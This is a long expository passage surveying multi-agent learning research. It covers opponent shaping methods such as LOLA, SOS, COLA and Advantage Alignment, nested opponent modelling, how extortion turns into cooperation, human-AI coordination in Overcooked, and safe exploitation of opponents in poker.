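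With Advantage Alignment, the models learned the best strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the other games they cooperated while punishing greedy players. Piche and colleagues then froze a trained model and let a naive learner train against it. The learner found no way to exploit the frozen model and moved towards cooperation. Here, too, the explicit agent model is used only during training. The method needs the other player's advantages while the model is learning, but the finished model receives only its own observations and the conversation.

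*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors. Over 100 simulated years, companies decide how much to spend on slowing climate change, and investors decide which companies to fund. With more than two agents, the formula replaces A²ₜ with the sum of all the other agents' current advantages. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended up with more total wealth than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and needed significantly less climate spending to reach the same final level of risk.

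Duque and colleagues had to change the simulation to get this result. With its default settings, selfish agents already did about as well as agents with strong incentives to protect the climate, so shaping had little to improve. The researchers made each dollar of climate spending 70 times as effective, which created a conflict between what was best for each company and what was best for all of them.

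## What happens when both agents model each other?

Most of the guides described so far dealt with learners that had no model of the guide. When two agents model each other, prediction becomes circular. To predict Ben, Ann has to know what Ben expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end.

When two players model each other, each has to know how far the other reasons in order to win, and reasoning further is not always better. Suppose beginners at rock-paper-scissors tend to play rock. Ann knows this and plays paper. Ben expects Ann to reason this way, so he plays scissors, and a player who reasons one step further than Ben plays rock, just as a beginner would. Ann, Ben and this third player each beat an opponent who is exactly one step behind, but Ben's scissors lose to a beginner's rock.

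### Stopping after a few levels

The usual solution is to cut off the regress. A level-0 agent acts at random or follows a simple rule, a level-1 agent gives the best response to a level-0 agent, and so on. In the example, beginners are at level 0, Ann is at level 1 and Ben is at level 2.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, describe a recent version. An agent can assume that everyone else is exactly one level below it, as Ben did, or that the others are spread over all the lower levels. In the second case, the probability of each level k comes from a Poisson distribution:

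P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

Here λ is the average level. Under the formula, a level-1 player is λ times as likely as a level-0 player. If λ is 1.5, Ben expects rock 40 percent of the time and paper 60 percent. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, paper scores 0.4 on average and scissors 0.2, so he should play paper. Scissors are better only if λ is above 2.

The agent first estimates λ as a/b, where a and b are numbers chosen in advance. After m rounds, the estimate becomes (a + the sum of the levels it has observed) / (b + m). This is quick to calculate, but the Poisson formula has only one adjustable number, λ, which limits the patterns it can fit. If Ben's opponent plays at level 1 in every round, his estimate approaches 1, and at λ = 1 the formula still makes levels 0 and 1 equally likely. He would keep playing paper and tying, although scissors would win every time.

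An agent at level K has to solve about K ordinary planning problems. It solves them once if it assumes that the others are all one level below it, but has to solve them again whenever λ changes if it assumes a spread of levels. To keep the second case manageable, Zhu and colleagues score each action as if the agent will know its opponent's level from the next step on. An agent that plans this way has no reason to test its opponent the way Sadigh and colleagues' car did by edging into the next lane. Zhu and colleagues' paper contains no experiments.

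### Beliefs about beliefs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, first published in 2005, developed a more general approach. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard description of an agent that plans with beliefs about a hidden state. In an interactive POMDP, the hidden state also includes a model of the other agent, and this model can contain the other agent's own beliefs. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates its belief B about the state s and the model m:

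B′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ B(s, m) P(b | m) P(s′ | s, a, b) P(o | s′, a, b) P(o₂ | s′, a, b)

The sum covers every earlier state and model, every action b the other agent might have taken, and every observation o₂ that would have changed its model from m to m′. The agent therefore works out what the other agent probably did, saw and concluded. Each agent can change the other's beliefs only by changing what the other observes, and an agent that plans with this formula takes that effect into account.

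One example is a game with two doors. Opening the door with a prize behind it gains 10 points, and opening the door with a tiger behind it loses 100. Listening for the tiger's growl loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. After two growls from the left, the tiger is on the left with a probability of 97 percent, and opening the right-hand door gains about 6.7 points on average. But there is a second player, and whenever either player opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again. If the second player opened a door between the two growls, the first growl no longer gives any information about where the tiger is. The probability is then only 85 percent, and opening the right-hand door yields an average of −6.5 points.

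An agent that treats the second player as noise assumes that player is equally likely to open a door on every turn. An agent that uses an interactive POMDP can reason that the second player has probably heard growls from the same side and is about to open a door.

Here too, the agent stops at a fixed level. If it considers M models at each of l levels, it has to solve about Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, so ten models and three levels require about 1,000. Each is already hard, and no algorithm can solve all such problems exactly if there is no limit on how far ahead the agent plans. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) points out that nesting worsens two existing difficulties: the huge number of possible beliefs, and the exponential growth in the number of plans as they get longer. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduce the first difficulty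 by tracking only a sample of beliefs at each level, but this doesn't reduce the number of plans.

An agent that stops at any finite level may fail to predict a more sophisticated one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) avoids levels by giving each agent a single model of the world that includes itself, so that it predicts its own actions along with everyone else's. If the true world is among the possibilities an agent considers, a condition called a "grain of truth", its predictions converge to the truth. The paper proves that idealised agents, which no real computer could run, can meet this condition while considering every computable world, so two of them can predict each other consistently. Such an agent also treats its own choices as evidence about similar agents, so it would cooperate with an exact copy of itself even in a single round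 of the prisoner's dilemma.

### When two LOLA agents meet

LOLA is a level-1 agent because it assumes its opponent is a naive learner. When two LOLA agents play each other, both make a false assumption. They still cooperated in Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments. However, *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) constructs a game in which the false assumption hurts both agents.

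Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y. Their returns are

V¹ = 2x − (x + y)² and V² = 2y − (x + y)²

Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but both lose if their efforts don't roughly cancel out. Naive learners stop adjusting when x + y = 1, where their returns add up to zero.

A LOLA rider would not stop there. It predicts that if it pedals harder, the other rider will ease off, which would raise its own return. Against a naive learner this works. The learner keeps reducing y so that the total stays near 1, and the LOLA rider's return keeps growing. But if both riders use LOLA, both push harder and neither gives way. They end up at

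x + y = (1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α)

where α is the step size. With α = 0.1, the total is 1.33 and the average return is −0.44 per rider. With α = 0.2, the total is 3 and the average return is −6. Smaller steps reduce the damage but make learning slower. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

The cause is LOLA's extra term, known as the shaping term. Without it, LOLA becomes Zhang and Lesser's earlier method, which the paper calls LookAhead. LookAhead agents settle at x + y = 1, but they mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS:

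update = LookAhead update + p × shaping term

The weight p lies between 0 and 1. SOS lowers it when the shaping term opposes the LookAhead update too strongly, and sets it close to zero when the agents are near a point where naive learners would stop.

SOS is guaranteed to converge to a stable fixed point, roughly the equivalent of a local optimum for several learners, if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. It also almost never gets stuck at a strict saddle, a resting point that the learners would leave if pushed slightly in some direction. These results don't guarantee that SOS will converge from every starting point or find a good equilibrium. In experiments, however, SOS played tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, and its average return in the tandem game was 0.

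### Would correct predictions solve the problem?

SOS limits the shaping, but each agent still assumes the other is a naive learner, even though both are shaping. Researchers had suspected that this inconsistency caused LOLA's arrogance. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *COLA* by removing the inconsistency.

One way to do this is to add levels. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, third-order LOLA assumes second-order LOLA, and so on. But the levels may not converge. In the tandem game with α = 1 and both riders starting at zero, a naive learner increases its force by 2, a LOLA agent by 6, and second- and third-order LOLA agents by 14 and 30. The levels converge if α is small enough.

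COLA avoids the climb by training two neural networks, f₁ and f₂, to produce updates that satisfy

f₁ = α∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ² + f₂) and f₂ = α∇₂V²(θ¹ + f₁, θ²)

In COLA, each agent's update accounts for the update the other agent actually makes. Training COLA's networks requires both agents' parameters and reward functions.

Willi and colleagues proved that consistent agents can still move away from stable fixed points. In the tandem game with α = 0.1, higher and higher orders of LOLA converge to a solution of the consistency equations in which the total force is about 1.17 and the average return is −0.2. That is about half the damage done by two LOLA agents. Each rider now predicts the other correctly, but both keep pushing because each would still gain if the other eased off. Inconsistency therefore can't fully explain the arrogance.

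Consistency had other benefits. COLA converged with a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. In a bargaining game, one player could offer to split $10 equally or to keep $8, and the other could reject the unequal offer, leaving both with nothing. With large steps, only COLA reliably reached the equal split, though with small steps every method reached the unequal one. In the prisoner's dilemma, COLA agents defected with small steps but earned close to the best possible total with large ones, although their policies were noisier than tit-for-tat.

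### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Trying to shape each other hurts the tandem riders because each wants the other to give way. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player wants the other to cooperate, and *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains how two selfish agents that try to guide each other can end up cooperating. The paper uses the earlier payoffs with 2 added to each, so mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection pays each 0, and if only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

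Learning-aware agents, which account for how their opponents learn, first trained against naive learners. Even the learning-aware agents that started out always defecting learned policies close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies. For example, an extortioner can earn three times as much as its opponent by cooperating with probability 5/7 if the opponent cooperated in the last round and never if it defected. An opponent that always defects gets 0, while one that always cooperates gets 0.43, so a naive learner gradually learns to cooperate on unfair terms.

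Suppose two of these extortioners meet. Each player's reward would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both get 0. Neither can extort the other, but each can raise its own reward by cooperating more, even though this initially raises the other's reward three times as much. Both therefore become more generous. When Meulemans and colleagues let two trained extortioners learn against each other, their policies became cooperative.

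The agents also had to keep meeting naive learners. In a mixed group, encounters with naive learners moved agents from constant defection towards extortion, while encounters with other learning-aware agents moved them from extortion towards cooperation. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because none of them could observe how a policy such as tit-for-tat changes a learner.

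This account also explains LOLA's success in the prisoner's dilemma. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts with the opponent's current policy. After one or two simulated updates, this learner still resembles the real opponent, so LOLA gets both kinds of pressure. After 20, it no longer does. Two LOLA agents that simulated 20 updates tried to extort each other, and both earned little. Their policies did extort a new naive learner, so they had not simply learned to defect. Cooperation improved when Meulemans and colleagues added an ordinary update against the opponent's current policy.

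One experiment tested the idea without giving agents access to each other's parameters, using recurrent neural networks that could remember several episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, three quarters of the opponents were naive learners, and the networks had to work out from the history which kind of opponent they faced. The networks extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. When the group had no naive learners, the networks failed to cooperate.

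The second game was CleanUp-lite, in which two players pick apples next to a river. Apples grow faster if someone cleans the river, but cleaning takes time and earns nothing directly. Players can also attack each other, which freezes the target for five steps. Learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to attack less. The naive learners still earned more than they did with guides trained by other methods. Pairs of learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less than pairs trained by those methods.

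### Learning within a single game

These experiments needed opponents that updated their weights while the guide observed them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) replaced those updates with in-context learning, in which a network uses the history so far to adapt during a game without changing its weights.

Their agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per game, with the same payoffs. Half the games were against another learning agent. The other half were against a fixed strategy described by five probabilities of cooperating, as in the LOLA experiments, but with the probabilities chosen at random. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they had.

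Weis and colleagues tried two ways of training. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that treats the other player as part of the environment. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is a practical approximation of the self-predicting agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. A single network predicts both players' moves and the rewards, and the agent chooses its action with the probability

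π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) exp(β Q̂(h, a))

where h is the history of the game and p(a | h) is the network's prediction of the agent's own next move. To estimate Q̂, the return after each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds. After each batch of games, the network is trained afresh on all the games so far, so its predictions come to include the improved choices. PPI and A2C agents both learned to cooperate with other learning agents.

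To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into three steps.

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during the game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by playing so that cooperation on unfair terms became the frozen agent's best response.
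3. They let two extortioners from the second step learn against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation during the game, and the updates to their weights then made this change permanent.

In the full experiment, every agent plays both roles. It adapts quickly within each game, as a naive learner does between games. Meanwhile, its weights slowly change in ways that exploit the other agent's adaptation. Partway through training, agents began each game by trying to extort each other and became more cooperative as the game went on.

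Two further experiments tested whether agents had to work out whom they were playing. In the first, agents received a label at the start of each game, which gave the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy or a row of zeros for a learning agent. In the second, agents never played fixed strategies. Agents trained with PPI and with A2C ended up defecting in both experiments. An agent doesn't need to adapt during a game if labels let it learn a separate response to each opponent, or if its opponents don't vary. Since neither agent adapts, neither can influence the other within a game, so neither has a reason to stop defecting.

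The third step was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

### The cost of being adaptable

The agents in these experiments come to cooperate because they can be extorted. Against the extortioner described above, an adaptable agent gets 0.43 per round if it cooperates and 0 if it refuses, so cooperating is the best response to an extortioner that will never change. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner is also learning and may offer better terms. Extortion turned into cooperation in the third step because both agents' weights were still changing.

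Developers usually freeze an agent's weights before releasing it. The agent may still adapt in context, and someone else could then train an opponent against it, as in the second step. The extortioners that Weis and colleagues trained this way earned about 0.9 per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. Mutual cooperation yields 1, so only the A2C agents gained more from extortion than from cooperating. The frozen agents in this test had only played against fixed strategies, so the experiment doesn't show how well the finished cooperators would resist extortion.

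In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their method, DUOS, to resist such opponents. DUOS learns a rule for updating an agent's policy from the agent's own experience. In each of six rounds, they trained an "exploiter" to earn as much as possible against the current rule, then added it to the opponents the rule faced. DUOS had the highest average score both in tournaments across five small games and when each method played against itself. But in training games between two copies of DUOS, each copy was credited with the average of their rewards, so cooperation between copies was partly built into the objective. Weis's agents, by contrast, maximised only their own rewards.

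### Beyond the prisoner's dilemma

The CleanUp-lite results are some evidence that extortion can lead to cooperation in more complicated games, but that experiment used naive learners that updated their weights. The evidence that in-context learning is enough comes from one game with two players, two moves and small networks. Weis and colleagues suggest that this result may carry over to large language models, which already learn in context and train on very varied data. However, Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models greedier, so the ability to learn in context is not sufficient. The models may also need to train against the right mix of opponents. Random strategies for the prisoner's dilemma are easy to generate because each takes only five numbers, but it is much less obvious how to choose a representative range of negotiators.

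This result does not hold in every game. In the tandem game, the riders could predict each other perfectly and still do worse than naive learners, because each gained when the other gave way.

Agents outside the laboratory may also know who they are dealing with, for example from an account name. A name reveals far less than the labels in Weis's experiment, which gave a fixed opponent's entire strategy. But if a name lets an agent choose its behaviour in advance instead of adapting, it could similarly weaken the pressure to cooperate.

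## What happens when the model of the other agent is wrong?

The best response to a predicted strategy can do very badly against a slightly different one. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player predicts that its opponent will play rock 40 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 percent each. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, the player should expect to earn 0.1 points per round by always playing paper. But if the opponent switches to scissors, the player loses a point every round. Choosing among the three moves at random would earn zero on average, whatever the opponent did. In zero-sum games, where one side wins what the other loses, a strategy with the highest guaranteed average payoff is an equilibrium strategy.

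An agent model can be wrong for four reasons.

| Source of error | How it leads to a bad move | What more observation does |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | An opponent that prefers scissors happens to start with several rocks, so the player chooses paper | Usually corrects the estimate |
| Misspecification | The opponent always plays what would have beaten the player's last move, but the model allows only fixed frequencies, so the player repeats its moves and loses | Doesn't help, because no frequencies fit |
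| The partner changes | The opponent notices the paper and switches to scissors, while old rounds still dominate the player's count | Helps if the player gives old rounds less weight |
| The partner misleads | The opponent plays rock while the stakes are low and scissors once they rise | Can strengthen the false impression |

Real failures often combine these problems. The gridworld teacher that mistook exploration for interest in the yellow key had a misspecified model and had seen only a few actions. LILI's air hockey blocker missed a person's shots because it had learned from a robot's more precise shots.

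### Teaching a dog that looks ahead

People make such errors too. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analysed how 305 people taught virtual dogs by reward and punishment. Each dog moved along a row of four tiles with its home at the right-hand end, starting on the tile next to the door. The participant had 40 steps to teach it to head for home from every tile, and gave it feedback between −1 and 1 after each step.

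A teacher that only rewards the dog for going home never gets to teach it about the other tiles. The best strategy is to drive the dog away from home, all the way to the left, with as little reward and punishment as possible, and then teach it to go right on the way back.

Most of the dogs were Q-learners, which estimate the long-term value of each action on each tile. After taking action a on tile s, arriving at s′ and receiving feedback r, a Q-learner makes the update

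Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α was 0.9. The last term is the value of the best action on the next tile, weighted by the discount factor γ. Another type of dog, the "action signalling" learner, ignored the next tile and treated feedback only as a sign of whether the action was right.

Punishment can backfire with a dog that looks ahead. Suppose the best action on the next tile has a value of 0.9, and the teacher gives the dog a reward of −0.5 for stepping there. A dog with γ = 0 lowers the step's value from 0 to −0.45, but a dog with γ = 0.9 raises it from 0 to 0.28, so the punished step becomes more attractive.

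| Type of dog | Share trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 56% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 51% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 42% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 28% |
| Action signalling | 35% |

Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher could train all these dogs equally fast. Their computed teacher always succeeded and took 11 steps on average, while people who succeeded took 17 to 19. The differences in the table therefore come from the human teachers, and Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect learners to be short-sighted. The difference between the most short-sighted and most far-sighted Q-learners was clearly significant, but some of the smaller differences were not.

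Another possible explanation is that short-sighted dogs may have been easier to predict from the screen, whatever people assumed beforehand. The screen showed the dog's current preferences and how each possible reward or punishment would change them, so participants could have noticed when a punishment was about to backfire. But in an earlier experiment with 791 recruits, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that such a preview improved people's teaching only slightly.

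### Cooking with a partner who isn't a copy

A program that trains by playing with copies of itself learns to play as if its partner will act as it would. In competitive games this does little harm, because an opponent's unexpected mistakes usually help the program. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argues that it does more harm in cooperative games, where a partner's mistakes can lower the program's own score. The paper gives two small example games in which the program moves first and a person second. In the competitive game, the program would score 3 points against a copy of itself, but it scores 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it would score 8 points with a copy of itself, but it scores only 1 if the person makes a mistake.

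Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in pots and serve the soup. They trained a network to imitate human players, using recordings of people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen. They then trained an agent to cooperate with this network. Other agents trained only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

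Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation of people scored significantly higher overall. It did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In one kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would go round in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

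But a human model can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues built two models that imitated people, each from a different half of the same recordings. A program that planned for one model but played with the other got stuck in loops, although it did well when it had the correct model. Real people also adapted to a stubborn partner more than the simulated ones did, which probably explains why the human model helped less with real people than in simulation.

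In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suspected that an agent trained in many different kitchens would have to learn more general ways of cooperating, even if it only played with copies of itself. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) confirmed this. Agents trained in a huge range of generated kitchens cooperated better with unfamiliar agents, and scored higher with people, than agents trained with varied partners.

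By November 2026, Zhang, Liang and colleagues had combined the two approaches in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their agent trained in generated kitchens with artificial partners of different skill levels. It also learned to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens that were new to the agent, it scored higher than five other methods, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

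When paired with a poorly trained artificial partner, this agent tended to finish one soup itself instead of relying on the partner to fill a second pot. But Zhang and colleagues found that the agent's internal state reflected the partner's general skill, not its specific intentions.

None of the agents in this comparison had learned from recordings of people. The results show that varied training can make up for the lack of a human model, but they don't show whether adding a good one would help further. Cooperation with people remains harder than cooperation between agents. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with several kinds of agent, and the human-agent teams generally scored lower than teams of two agents.

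### Why hidden cards defeat counting

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can count an opponent's moves, and if the opponent's strategy is fixed, the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities. In poker, some of the information the player needs is hidden. Kuhn poker has three cards: a king, a queen and a jack. Each player gets one, and if one player bets and the other folds, neither sees the other's card. Suppose an opponent holding a queen calls half of all bets. After betting, the player sees the queen only if the opponent calls, so a player who counts only revealed hands would conclude that the opponent always calls with a queen.

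Bayesian Best Response, a standard remedy, draws a small sample of complete opponent strategies before the game starts. It uses Bayes' rule to weight them by how well they fit the play so far, then plays against the weighted average. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that this average may never approach the opponent's true strategy, even if that strategy never changes.

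The proof needs only rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent plays rock 80 percent of the time and none of the sampled strategies plays it more than 50 percent, no average of them can get above 50. The method can fail even when the right average exists. Suppose the opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the sample contains these strategies:

| Sampled strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
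|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

Weighting the three equally would give exactly the right answer. But Bayes' rule assumes that only one of them is correct. Each set of one rock, one paper and one scissors from the opponent multiplies a strategy's weight by the product in the last column. After 300 rounds with 100 of each move, A has more than 600 times the weight of C. The player is now almost certain that the opponent rarely plays rock, so it plays scissors every time. It expects to win 0.2 points per round but averages zero, and an opponent that noticed could beat it by playing rock.

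Ganzfried's method searches all possible strategies instead of a sample. It looks for the probabilities y that maximise

Σᵣ (αᵣ − 1) log yᵣ + Σₜ log( Σᵣ qᵣ yᵣ )

In this formula, r is a sequence of moves the opponent might make with a particular card, and yᵣ is the probability that its strategy assigns to that sequence. The numbers αᵣ represent the player's prior beliefs. For each hand t, the inner sum includes only the sequences that fit what the player saw, each weighted by qᵣ, which reflects how likely the cards were. A fold therefore counts partly as a folded queen and partly as a folded jack. If every αᵣ is at least 1, the function has no local peaks lower than the highest one, so a program can find the maximum efficiently.

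Ganzfried proves that a player's estimate of its opponent's strategy approaches the true strategy if the player keeps making observations that together can identify it. Always playing the best response to the current estimate doesn't ensure those observations, because a player that never bets, for example, never finds out how its opponent responds to a bet.

In Kuhn poker, Ganzfried tested the method against 100 random opponents for 3,000 hands each. By the end it was earning 0.573 per hand, compared with 0.557 for Bayesian Best Response and 0.576 for a player that knew the opponent's strategy. The most profitable equilibrium strategy earned 0.173. The flaw in Bayesian Best Response therefore made little difference here, although Ganzfried notes that larger games may need far more samples. The test opponents used fixed strategies drawn from the distribution the player assumed.

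### The pool shark

A pool shark plays badly until someone agrees to play for money, and then plays well. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of deception against learners that judge an opponent only by how often it has made each move.

In a version of one of their games, a player shows heads or tails and a learner tries to guess which. A correct guess wins the learner a point from the player, and a wrong guess loses it one. The learner can also pass, for a tiny reward. It always chooses whatever would have earned the most against the player's past moves. The player alternates between heads and tails:

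| Round | Record so far | Learner | Player shows | Player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Guesses tails by default | Heads | 1 |
| 2 | 1 head | Guesses heads | Tails | 1 |
| 3 | 1 head, 1 tail | Passes | Heads | 0 |
| 4 | 2 heads, 1 tail | Guesses heads | Tails | 1 |

From then on, the player wins a point every second round. If it had announced fixed probabilities and kept to them, it could have earned at most zero on average. Ahmadi and colleagues call the difference the deception bonus. The learner always counts past moves accurately, but the player chooses those moves to steer the learner's guesses.

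Some games offer no such bonus, including those in which one of the learner's actions is best whatever the other player does. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that finding the best deception, or even one guaranteed to come close, is NP-hard in general. This difficulty gives the learner limited protection, since simple alternation is enough to beat it in the guessing game.

### Limiting what a wrong model can cost

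Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a compromise in 2007 called the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the player most. In a zero-sum game, it picks the strategy σ that maximises

p u(σ, σ̂) + (1 − p) min_τ u(σ, τ)

where u is the player's expected payoff, σ̂ is the predicted strategy and τ is any strategy the opponent might use. At p = 0 this gives an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 a full best response.

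In the opening example, where the player predicts 40 percent rock, the formula gives three different answers as p increases.

| Trust in the model | Strategy | Gain if the model is right | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.83 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| p from 0.83 to 0.95 | Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| p above 0.95 | Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

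The middle strategy gets two thirds of the possible gain with a third of the risk. A simpler compromise, playing paper in two thirds of the rounds and choosing at random in the rest, would gain the same 0.067 but risk 0.67. It sometimes plays scissors, the worst move against the predicted opponent, and never plays extra rock to guard against an opponent who plays scissors. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that a restricted Nash response is also the best response to the model among all strategies whose worst-case loss stays below some limit.

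That limit can depend on how much the player has already won. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) builds on a method called "risk what you've won in expectation", which keeps a running budget k:

kₜ₊₁ = kₜ + u(σₜ, bₜ) − v

Here v is the payoff the player can guarantee itself, bₜ is what the opponent did in round t, and u(σₜ, bₜ) is the average payoff of the player's strategy σₜ against bₜ. The budget k starts at zero and grows when the opponent's mistakes give the player more than v. In each round, the player chooses the best response to its model among the strategies whose worst-case loss is no more than k. An opponent that pretends to be weak can then win back what it gave away, but on average no more. The 2023 paper adapts the method to players that know only an approximate equilibrium, as in most large games, and the guarantee weakens by the size of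 the approximation error.

This method depends on opponents making mistakes that lose points even to an equilibrium player, such as folding the best possible hand in poker. Rock-paper-scissors has no such mistakes. The equilibrium player chooses at random and earns zero on average against everyone, so the budget never rises above zero and the player can never exploit its opponent.

### Waiting for evidence and checking the strategy

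In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) allow a small fixed risk from the start. Their program plays Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. It begins with an equilibrium strategy and proceeds in four steps.

1. It counts the opponent's actions in 12 kinds of situation and calculates a confidence interval for each frequency.
2. If an interval lies more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency, it adds the deviation to its model, using the smallest deviation that the interval allows.
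3. It calculates restricted responses for several values of p.
4. It works out exactly how much each response would lose per hand to the worst possible opponent, and uses a response only if this is within the budget, normally 0.15 chips.

Because the last step doesn't use the model, a wrong model can make the program miss gains or take small losses, but it can't make the expected loss exceed the budget. The actual result of a hand still depends on the cards.

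Over 800 hands against each of 24 flawed opponents, the program eventually gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play. A player that knew each opponent's strategy would have gained 1.169. Li and Huang also tested a program that used the same model but played a full best response half the time. It gained slightly more, 0.227, but its worst-case loss reached 2.04 chips per hand, more than 13 times the budget. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) analyses such mixtures, in which greater trust in the model raises both the possible gain and the possible loss.

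Li and Huang also tested the program against a poker version of the pool shark. This opponent played badly until the program began to exploit it, then switched to the best response against the program's new strategy. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

This caution makes the program slow to start exploiting its opponents. To confirm that an opponent does something 28 percent of the time instead of 10, it needs about 1,000 observations, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each kind of situation. When opponents made small errors in many situations instead of one obvious blunder, the program began to exploit only 1 of 12 within 800 hands, 5 within 2,400 and 7 within 5,000. The program also has to solve the whole game to calculate the worst case, which isn't feasible for full-size poker.

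### StratFormer

An agent can instead learn in training how far to move away from equilibrium play. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, trained a transformer to play Leduc hold'em, giving it running statistics on how often the opponent folded, called and raised. It first learned to predict opponents while playing an equilibrium strategy. It then learned to choose its own actions by minimising

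λ × (mismatch with equilibrium play) + (1 − λ) × (mismatch with the best response)

where λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.4). The number ε measures how exploitable the training opponent is, in big blinds (a standard unit of poker stakes) per hand. StratFormer therefore learned to stay closer to equilibrium play against strong opponents and to exploit weak ones fully.

The final test used 12 new opponents and one that played the equilibrium strategy. The table gives some of the results as the difference between what StratFormer earned and what an equilibrium player earned with the same cards.

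| Opponent | ε | StratFormer's gain per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 0 | −0.050 |
| Slightly too passive | 0.15 | −0.058 |
| Calls slightly too often | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Much too passive | 0.33 | +0.139 |
| Much too loose and aggressive | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Raises wildly | 1.26 | +0.821 |

StratFormer gained against 8 of the 12 flawed opponents, and Caen and colleagues count six of these gains as statistically significant. The average gain was 0.106, but it was 0.04 without the wildest opponent. StratFormer did worse than equilibrium play against the three opponents closest to equilibrium, though one of these differences could be due to chance. Its largest loss was to the opponent that called slightly too often, probably because StratFormer bluffed too much against a player who rarely folded.

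Caen and colleagues also trained a version to imitate only best responses. In a shorter test, it gained about as much from flawed opponents, 0.102 on average, but lost 0.101 to the equilibrium player. Including some equilibrium play in the training therefore seems to have halved that loss without reducing the gains.

However, an equilibrium player does not try to exploit its opponent, so the loss of 0.050 is not a worst case. An opponent that had studied StratFormer could win more, and StratFormer's design does not limit how much. Li and Huang's program does limit its possible losses, but it is slower to exploit small errors.

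### Caution when the game isn't zero-sum

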